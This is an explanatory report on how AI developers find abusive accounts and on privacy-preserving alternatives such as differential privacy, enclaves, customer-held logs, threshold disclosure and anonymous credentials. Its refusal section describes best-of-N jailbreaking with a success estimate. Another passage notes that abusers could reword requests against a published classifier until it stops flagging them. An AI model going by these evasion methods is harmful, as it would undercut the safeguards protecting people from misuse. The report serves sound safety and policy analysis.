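A court or a buyer in a bankruptcy sale could still obtain the original conversations behind Anthropic Insights or Urania while the company keeps them. Google could hand over Recorder's encrypted transcripts but not the means to read them, as long as the enclaves remain secure. Apple could provide only noisy answers from its polling, though the Siri transcripts that users agreed to share are readable.

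## Deployed systems: how AI developers find abusive accounts

Investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic find abusive accounts by reading conversations, checking what the same account did earlier, and looking for other accounts that behave similarly or share payment details. They do not look for these accounts in anonymous statistics. An LDP report contains only a noisy answer to one question, which is almost useless for picking out an account when abuse is rare.

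Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the work in general terms. Staff learn of suspicious activity from automated tools, enforcement colleagues, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. A statistic could prompt an investigation, but the later steps require a particular account.

### Networks that look ordinary one account at a time

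In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models legitimately. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

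Few of these accounts would have looked suspicious on their own. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that any business customer might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. The pattern became clear only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts behind DeepSeek's campaign also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

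The main obstacle here, more than local noise, is that a classifier on one user's device has access only to that user's conversations, so it cannot determine whether the account belongs to a network. Even if every device could determine this, 24,000 accounts would be only 2.8 times the standard error of 8,660 in the example of 100 million accounts, and below the detection floor of 28,500. The estimate would exceed the alarm threshold about 87% of the time, but the developer still would not know which accounts to ban.

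Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes smaller networks that Anthropic attributes to other campaigns by Chinese companies. The table compares them with the same standard error.

| Operation | Fraudulent accounts | Share of the 8,660 error |
|---|---|---|
| Three distillation campaigns, February 2026 | About 24,000 | 280% |
| Moonshot, passing its own customers' requests to Claude | 5,380 | 62% |
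| Alibaba, first of two main pools | Nearly 5,000 | 58% |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | 17% |
| Zhipu | 273 | 3% |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If a developer capped each account's count at 200 messages a day and estimated the average across 100 million accounts, the campaign's accounts would raise that average by about 0.007 messages, less than half the estimate's standard error.

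When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved the campaign's traffic to the second. Investigators therefore need ways to link activity that still work after an account is banned. They also have to separate distillation traffic from unrelated customers' requests, because the services that resell access to Claude mix the two.

The September report also covers a Chinese studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who paid for messages and believed they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that people were being deceived or charged for messages. A classifier that correctly labeled each conversation from its text would have labeled most of them "role play".

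### One account, read over several weeks

A small operation can still be serious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

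OpenAI concluded from the two requests together that the operation was real. The first alone could have been an idea that the user dropped, and the second was an editing job. OpenAI then used a hashtag from the status report to find matching posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. Other reports that the user wanted edited described hundreds of operators, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese government. In one case, operators had spread a fake obituary of a living dissident, and investigators found traces of it online.

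OpenAI could not confirm everything the user claimed. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have reached hardly anyone, as its YouTube videos had at most four views each. But OpenAI got a rare description of a much larger effort from the account. In the 100-million example, one account equals about 0.01% of the count's standard error, and its report would be mixed in with 25 million false yeses.

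Investigators can also start from an outside lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Such a lead is useful only if the developer has identifiable accounts to check it against. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned, so we cannot compare the network's size with the noise that randomized response adds.

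The text of a conversation can reveal abuse that its topic category would hide. In an earlier Cambodian scam, OpenAI found users who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Topic counts would have included them under "tax".

### The abuse that nobody found

Public reports describe only the abuse that investigators caught and chose to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks since February 2024, and Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. In a separate study of cyberattacks, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out other banned accounts because it lacked the detail to assess their techniques.

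These numbers therefore cannot give a base rate. They probably also overrepresent careless users. Anthropic observes that people who state a harmful purpose openly tend to be less sophisticated, while more capable ones make each request look legitimate. A noisy count of all users could include abusers whom investigators have missed, but only if the classifier detects their abuse.

### Clio with and without account names

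Anthropic uses Clio for both research and safety enforcement, and *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes how the two versions differ. Research runs anonymize the data and give employees no access to the original conversations. Results from safety runs can be linked to individual accounts, and Anthropic restricts access to them to a small number of authorized staff.

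This is direct evidence that counting and flagging need different data. The research results are far more detailed than anything LDP could provide, but Anthropic's safety staff could not use them to ban anyone because they do not identify accounts. The minimum group size would also remove a lone account like the one OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement.

The safeguards that make the research version of Clio acceptable to users would defeat the purpose of the safety version. A user who reads that Clio protects privacy therefore needs to know which version that refers to.

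### From a flag to a ban or a police report

Automated classifiers do most of the initial screening. Anthropic can then issue warnings or strikes, or restrict, suspend or ban the account, and its investigators look for related activity on other accounts. OpenAI has added a step that depends on an account's history. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT can now end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats.

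The most serious decision for a developer is whether to report a user to the police. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news story based on reporting by USA Today, describes a Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI. He first told ChatGPT about a breakup, then threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. An officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. The woman had also saved threatening messages he had sent her. Police arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

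A single angry message would have been much weaker evidence. The officer's judgment depended on the wording and how it developed over weeks. The police needed a name to find the woman and check that she was safe.

Developers can make the wrong decision about an account even with full access to its conversations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose owner had violated the company's rules on violence. Human reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

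O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning, which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. It would report the same account today. O’Leary also disclosed that the suspect had opened a second account despite the ban, and that OpenAI discovered it only after the suspect's name became public.

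Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Nobody outside the company can tell how many accounts its reviewers considered or how many referrals were justified. OpenAI plans to begin regular safety reports in early 2027.

Even so, these cases are rare. OpenAI reported roughly 800 million weekly users in 2025, so if each referral concerned a different person, about one user in four million was referred. For half of the noisy yeses to be correct at that base rate, ε would have to be about 15.2, which means practically no noise.

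### Reporting child sexual abuse material

US law requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The law does not require services to search for the material. Since 2024, services have had to preserve what they report for a year.

This duty concerns a particular file or conversation. Neither an estimate that 20,000 accounts uploaded such material nor a noisy yes from one account would give the police anything to investigate.

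OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 15,079 for the same period. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse material not yet catalogued, and 193 concerned other offenses against children, such as grooming and trafficking.

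Hash matching suits this purpose because it identifies a specific known file. A developer that received only LDP reports could not match files and would rarely learn enough about an incident to have a duty to report it. The developer could therefore comply with this law even if its strict privacy design left a child's abuser undiscovered.

### How long conversations remain available

Investigators can read only what the company has kept. OpenAI said during the New York Times case that it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer rules in late 2025 set the same 30-day limit for deleted chats and a five-year limit for users who let the company train models on their conversations. If a classifier flagged a conversation as a violation, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

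A flagged conversation therefore stays exposed for longer, even if the classifier flagged it by mistake. Governments can also delay deletion. Under US law, an agency can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, though it needs a separate legal demand to see the data.

For business customers with zero-data-retention contracts, a classifier can still check a prompt before the system discards it, but investigators have little or no history to read.

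Anthropic reports that in May 2026 its biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and that hid their prompts behind a zero-retention service. The investigators could see this much because the platform's developers had also used ordinary accounts.

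Anthropic banned those accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that offering its models safely for such research requires evidence of who the user is and enough stored data to identify misuse. That argument is strongest for a small set of dangerous capabilities, and it does not show that a developer needs to keep everyone's conversations about everyday matters such as cooking or minor health problems.

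### The case against monitoring accounts

Monitoring flags some accounts wrongly. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of appeals it grants. The table combines Anthropic's latest figures with its figures for early 2025 and those for late 2025, which the anonymous campaign site No AI Lockout copied from Anthropic's website.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
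|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The latest total of 11.4 million includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, so most of them may have had nothing to do with dangerous requests. Many could belong to networks that create accounts by the thousand. But the share of appeals that succeed has more than tripled since early 2025, which is a reason to worry about how accurate the bans are.

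The number of wrong bans is hard to estimate from appeals. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would be wrong. That figure is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and operators of fake accounts can open new ones. Still, some innocent users will have given up or never known they could appeal.

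A wrongly banned user can lose saved work as well as access to a chatbot. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a computer science student describes losing study notes and debugging conversations. The student says OpenAI had already emailed other users to admit that it had deactivated their accounts by mistake. One forum post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but losses like these are why No AI Lockout wants every appeal to receive a real review and a reason.

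Human review reduces wrong bans, but it requires reviewers to read more users' conversations. In the fraud example, the imperfect classifier would flag about 1,009,000 accounts. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 84,000 hours, nearly all of it spent reading the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. A stricter classifier would avoid flagging most of these people but would miss more fraudsters.

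Developers' reading of user activity can extend well beyond suspected abusers. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also saw sensitive requests, some containing passwords and internal company documents, from people who thought they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models. Those companies had secretly passed the requests to Anthropic, whose public report describes several of the cases.

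Stored conversations are also open to legal demands. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 620 for other information, such as account details. These numbers are small for a service of its size, but a single request can expose years of someone's private questions if the company still has them.

Monitoring may also deter lawful use. A novelist might avoid asking how a poison works, and someone troubled by violent thoughts might stop talking about them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people mention violence when they discuss the news, write fiction or express fear and anger, and says the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish these uses from threats. But users cannot know in advance how a classifier or reviewer will interpret their messages. OpenAI's looser criteria for police referrals may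 prevent some attacks, but they also give innocent users more reason to worry.

Counts of bans and referrals cannot measure this cost, because they don't include the questions people decide not to ask. Noisy statistics could help. Suppose 0.15% of 800 million weekly users discuss suicide or self-harm, and every user answers a yes-or-no question about this at ε = ln 3 in one week before a new referral policy and one week after. A 10% fall in the number who discuss it would be 120,000 people, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, so the developer would probably detect the change. The developer would still have to find out whether people no longer needed to talk or had become afraid to.

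## Designs that try to keep privacy and still flag accounts

A report with a small ε cannot identify a rare abuser, so a developer that wants both private statistics and enforcement has to let some information bypass the noise. The developer can limit who reads that information, how long it is kept, or how much evidence must build up before anyone sees it.

### A short-lived safety log beside the statistics

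The simplest design has two channels. Analysts receive noisy answers and may keep them for years. A readable copy of each conversation goes to a separate safety log, which only a few investigators can open and which the developer deletes after a few weeks.

Anthropic has run the second channel for its most capable models, without LDP alongside it. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, business customers with zero-data-retention contracts had to accept 30-day storage from June 9, 2026, to use those models. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged text after 30 days but can keep flagged content longer. OpenAI also says it may keep a copy of temporary ChatGPT chats for up to 30 days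 for safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025).

In a two-channel system, the LDP guarantee covers only the statistics. While the log exists, the developer holds the true value behind every noisy report, so users in the log are protected from the developer only by its own access rules. Once the developer deletes the log, users are protected again, except those the classifier flagged, rightly or wrongly.

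A developer with a complete log has little reason to add local noise, because it could compute far more accurate statistics from the log using central noise and delete the log on schedule. Using both channels makes more sense when the log covers only some of the traffic, such as requests to the most dangerous models, and LDP covers the rest.

Users have to trust the developer's staff, its security and its promise to delete. A court can override that promise, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. The log also misses slow patterns. In the Florida case, the sheriff's office read two months of messages, and a 30-day log would have kept the early ones only if a classifier had flagged them.

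Some customers refused the terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on one of the covered models because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but that it needed the data to detect attacks that span many requests.

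### Leaving the log with the customer

Both companies have since moved toward storing the log where their own staff cannot read it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a business keeps its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, and sends any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate.

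The system entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot review the conversations.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of the technical guide, describes how it works. When a classifier refers an exchange for checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's storage with a 30-day expiry. OpenAI keeps an index of these records but no copies. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. It can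 then act against the account, and the customer can choose to share the text in an appeal. OpenAI does keep images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review.

Software still has to decrypt the conversations to scan them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". When the two companies announced their plans, neither had published its criteria for unsafe use or an independent audit of its design.

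The customer is often not the person typing. An employee who asks a work chatbot about an illness gains privacy from the developer but not from the employer, whose security team controls the log. This arrangement suits a bank that wants to detect a rogue employee or a stolen password. If the customer is the abuser, as with the studio that ran fake dating profiles, the arrangement fails unless the developer also receives the alert, which OpenAI's version provides for.

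Neither system covers consumer accounts. OpenAI has described a long-term plan for these accounts that would encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device and detect safety problems automatically. Only serious misuse would reach a small team of human reviewers.

### Refusing and reporting nothing

A developer can also give up on flagging accounts and instead try to stop each harmful request as it arrives. The chatbot refuses to answer, and no record of the refusal leaves the place where the model runs.

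In May 2026, Meta announced a consumer service of this kind, WhatsApp's Incognito Chat with Meta AI. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how it works. The user's phone checks the code in Meta's enclave, then sends an encrypted prompt through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so that Meta does not see who sent it. The enclave generates an answer, encrypts it and erases the conversation from memory.

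Safety checks run inside the enclave too. Meta trained the model to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers can trigger a refusal even when the model would have answered. The system temporarily blocks users who keep trying to get around the safeguards, and refers users who mention suicide to sources of help. Meta sets the thresholds but never sees the prompt, the classifier's decision or the refusal. A person can review an exchange only if the user reports it.

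Every user, including abusive ones, keeps their privacy from Meta if the enclave works. Users must trust the makers of its chips, the auditors who checked the code, and Fastly's independence from Meta. One audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious, including a way for a malicious server to read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. Researchers have broken other enclaves by attaching equipment to a server's memory, and Meta's enclave servers are in its own data centers.

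Refusal works best against a request that is harmful by itself. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters about a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation. In another, the user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Without access to the first conversation, a chatbot might reasonably answer both questions.

Repetition is another weakness. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times, hoping one version gets through. If each version has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 versions has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Temporary blocks slow this down, but without a lasting record the attacker can resume later.

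The developer also cannot make the kind of referral that OpenAI made in Florida. Christakis and Swire point out that this may reduce the developer's legal liability, because many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew. They suggest that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the developer chooses what its classifiers and model will refuse.

LDP fits this design well. The enclave could record whether it refused a user that week, randomize the yes or no, and send only the randomized answer. A developer could then see whether refusals had doubled after a new jailbreak spread, without learning who had tried it. The count would include only attempts the safeguards caught, so a jailbreak that always worked would not appear in it.

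### An enclave that releases only flags

An enclave could also keep each account's encrypted history, run a classifier over weeks of conversations, and give the developer the names of the accounts that the classifier flags. The developer would learn nothing about the other accounts except that the classifier had not flagged them.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is the closest current service, although its announcement describes encryption keys and access rules, not an enclave. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that enclaves and signed proofs of the code they run could support strong safety checks while limiting access to user data. Unsolved problems include trust boundaries, appeals and software updates.

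People whom the classifier flags lose the privacy guarantee. The flags cannot have a small ε, because the limit on statistical tests applies to any output that names accounts. With the imperfect classifier from the fraud example, about 99% of the names the enclave released would belong to innocent people. The enclave would keep the text of the other 99 million accounts private, which is an improvement over a readable log, but it would not make the flags more accurate.

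A wrongly flagged user also needs someone to review the evidence. If only the enclave can read the conversation, a reviewer cannot tell whether the classifier wrongly flagged a novelist writing about a poisoning unless the user agrees to release the text or the enclave releases it with the flag.

A flag-only enclave is meant to single people out, so the choice of what to look for matters far more than in Google's enclave for Recorder, which releases only noisy totals. If someone changed the classifier's instructions from "find fraud" to "find critics of the government", the same hardware would produce a list of critics.

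Users therefore have to trust whoever approves the classifier as well as the chip maker. Publishing the classifier's code and instructions would let outsiders see what it looks for, but abusers could then run it themselves and reword their requests until it stopped flagging them. A developer could instead show the classifier only to independent inspectors, but users would then have to trust the inspectors.

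### Apple's threshold for reporting images

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. To keep one accidental match from exposing anyone, Apple would learn about an account's matches only after they passed a threshold. The threshold would initially be 30 images, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

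The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo with NeuralHash, a program that gives the same result for slightly altered copies of an image. It would compare the fingerprint with a scrambled list of fingerprints of known abuse images, using cryptography that hid the result from the phone, and then attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload. Apple's server could open the outer layer of a voucher only if the photo matched the list. The inner layer would contain a small version of the photo, encrypted with a key that belonged to the account.

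Each matching voucher also carried one share of that key. Threshold secret sharing makes the shares useless until there are enough of them. If the threshold were two, the secret could be the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share could be one point on the line. Many lines pass through a single point, so one share reveals nothing about the secret, but two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. For a threshold of 30, the phone would use a curve with 30 unknown coefficients, and 29 points would still leave every value of the secret possible.

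After the thirtieth match, Apple could rebuild the key and a person could look at the matched images. If they were illegal, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, according to *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021).

Apple claimed that its chance of wrongly flagging an account was one in a trillion. It set its threshold by cautiously assuming that NeuralHash would falsely match one photo in a million. If false matches were independent, a library would need nearly six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. But false matches need not be independent. Someone may have 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene, and if one falsely matches, the others may too. An attacker can also make matching images on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced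 two different images with the same fingerprint.

Below the threshold, the design was meant to hide even the number of matches. Phones would send some fake matching vouchers so that Apple could not be sure how many were real. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* criticized Apple for never stating how much uncertainty the fake vouchers added, which differential privacy would have quantified with ε.

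Critics objected mainly to how the system might be used in the future. The blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that Apple had chosen to scan only iCloud uploads, and that nothing in the system prevented it from scanning photos that never left the phone. Others feared that governments would make Apple search for political images. Apple replied that it would refuse, and would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries. Users would still have had to trust Apple and those organizations, because they could not inspect the original images.

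Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, it told a child-safety group that scanning private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

A chatbot company could use the same method to match known text, such as a widely copied jailbreak prompt. To catch new scams, which are not on any list, it would have to count a classifier's flags, which are much less reliable than fingerprint matches. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations and the threshold is 30 flags. An innocent user with 1,000 conversations would have about a one in five million chance of reaching the threshold, but one with 2,000 would have about a 2% chance. Errors would also be concentrated among certain users. If the classifier flagged 30% of a crime novelist's conversations,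 the novelist would reach the threshold after about 100 conversations.

A high threshold also misses serious abuse that appears in only a few requests. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement revealed the operation in two requests.

### Anonymous credentials

A provider can enforce some rules without identifying the account. An anonymous credential lets a user prove something about their account, such as that it is paid for and not banned, without revealing which account it is.

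The basic tool is the blind signature, which David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. In the RSA version, the developer has a public key (N, e) and a private key d. The user's device picks a random serial number m and a random mask r, and sends m·r^e to the developer. The developer signs this product by raising it to the power d, which gives m^d·r, with all arithmetic modulo N. The device divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on a number the developer has never seen. When the device later uses m and its signature as a token, the developer can verify the signature and check that nobody has used the serial number before, but cannot tell which account received the token.

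If the developer signs 200 single-use tokens a day for each account, no account can send more than 200 requests a day. Apple already uses such tokens for requests to the servers that run its larger AI models. With this cap, the Alibaba campaign would have needed about 15,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500, which would have made it more expensive. Tokens could also limit forged telemetry if the developer accepted only one anonymous report per account.

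Bans are harder because the developer does not know whom to ban. In a 2007 design by Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith, each session leaves a ticket that looks random. If a session turns out to be abusive, the developer blacklists its ticket. At the next login, the user's device proves that none of the blacklisted tickets came from its credential, without revealing anything else. The proof takes longer as the blacklist grows, so the design suits a small forum better than a company that bans millions of accounts.

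Anonymous credentials hide a user's identity but not the content of their conversations. A person or program still has to read a conversation to decide whether it is abusive, and a prompt that contains the user's name can identify them. Users also have to trust the developer not to link sessions through IP addresses or payment records.

The police cannot act on a ticket, and investigators cannot find a network through shared payment methods if the system hides which account each request came from. A banned person can come back with a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge suspect did. To prevent this, the developer would have to tie credentials to something scarce, such as an official identity document. Whoever issues the credentials would then know every user's identity, but not what they asked.

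### Definitions that exempt some people

Three groups of researchers have instead changed what privacy means, so that the guarantee protects most people and deliberately leaves out the rest.

Kearns, Roth, Wu and Yaroslavtsev (2016) divide a population into a targeted group, such as terrorists or carriers of a disease, and a protected group. Their algorithms search a social network for targets. Changing one protected person's links can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, but links between targets have no such protection.

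The search starts from a known target and investigates that person's contacts. It chooses whom to investigate next by scoring people on their closeness to the targets found so far, adding noise to the scores and taking the highest. Kearns and colleagues proved that the resulting list of targets reveals little about any protected person's connections. A developer could use the same search to find fraudulent accounts linked by payment cards. But the guarantee covers only the list of targets, so an investigator may still read an innocent person's conversations to find out that the person is innocent.

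One-sided differential privacy, which Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts with a policy that labels each record as sensitive or not. The usual inequality applies only when the record being replaced is sensitive. If innocent accounts are the sensitive ones, then for every possible report y,

Pr[y | innocent] ≤ e^ε · Pr[y | abusive],

but the inequality does not have to hold with the two sides exchanged. Two innocent users, one asking about cancer and one about recipes, are still protected in both directions.

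This removes the obstacle to flagging, because a device could send nothing for an innocent account and name an abusive one with probability 1 − e^(−ε). At ε = ln 3 and with a perfect classifier, the developer would catch about 6,700 of the 10,000 fraudsters and flag no innocent users. Under ordinary LDP at any finite ε, a design that flags some abusive accounts must also flag some innocent ones. The remaining third of the fraudsters go unreported so that silence doesn't prove an account innocent. In other settings, such proof could expose a secret. A location history that omitted only visits to clinics, for example, would show when someone had been to one.

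Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019) use the data to determine who is exempt from full protection. They proved that ordinary differential privacy cannot identify anomalies accurately, because its results must stay nearly the same when one record changes, and whether a record is an anomaly can depend on that record alone. Their alternative, sensitive privacy, protects every record that is normal or would become normal if a few other records changed, and gives clear outliers less protection. In one of their definitions, an anomaly is a record with very few others close to it.

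Outliers are often not abusers. A patient with a rare disease may have few neighbors in the data and could lose privacy protection, while the hundreds of accounts that sent Claude variations of one prompt would be close together and look normal.

These definitions are mathematically sound, but they don't specify who decides which people to exempt. Kearns and colleagues take the targeted group as given. Someone also has to write the policy in one-sided privacy and choose how isolated a record must be to be exempt in sensitive privacy. A government that classified its critics as targets could satisfy any of the three definitions.

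A developer also cannot know that an account is abusive until a person or program has examined its conversations. Kearns's investigators and the party that searches for anomalies both need access to the true data. The one-sided method could run on a phone, but an abuser could alter the app so that it reported nothing. In practice, a classifier assigns the labels. With the classifier from the fraud example, the one-sided method at ε = ln 3 would name about 6,000 fraudsters and 667,000 innocent people. The definition would not protect those innocent people, because the policy had labeled their data as not sensitive.

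| Design | Statistics | Flagging | Whom users must trust | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDP with a short safety log | Noisy | Yes, for recent activity | Developer's staff and deletion | Court orders, leaks, false flags kept for longer |
| Log held by the customer | Not included | Yes | The customer and the scanning software | The customer may be the abuser |
| Refusal only | Noisy counts of refusals | No | Chip makers and code auditors | Harm spread over many chats |
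| Flag-only enclave | Accurate totals possible | Yes | Chip makers and whoever sets the criteria | False flags, broader criteria |
| Threshold disclosure | Not included | Only after repeated matches | Whoever compiles the list | Rare but serious acts, broader lists |
| Anonymous credentials | One report per account | Caps and bans without names | The developer not to link sessions | New accounts, no police referrals |
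| Exempting a target group | Protected for everyone else | Yes | Whoever defines the group and holds the data | Innocent people labeled as targets |
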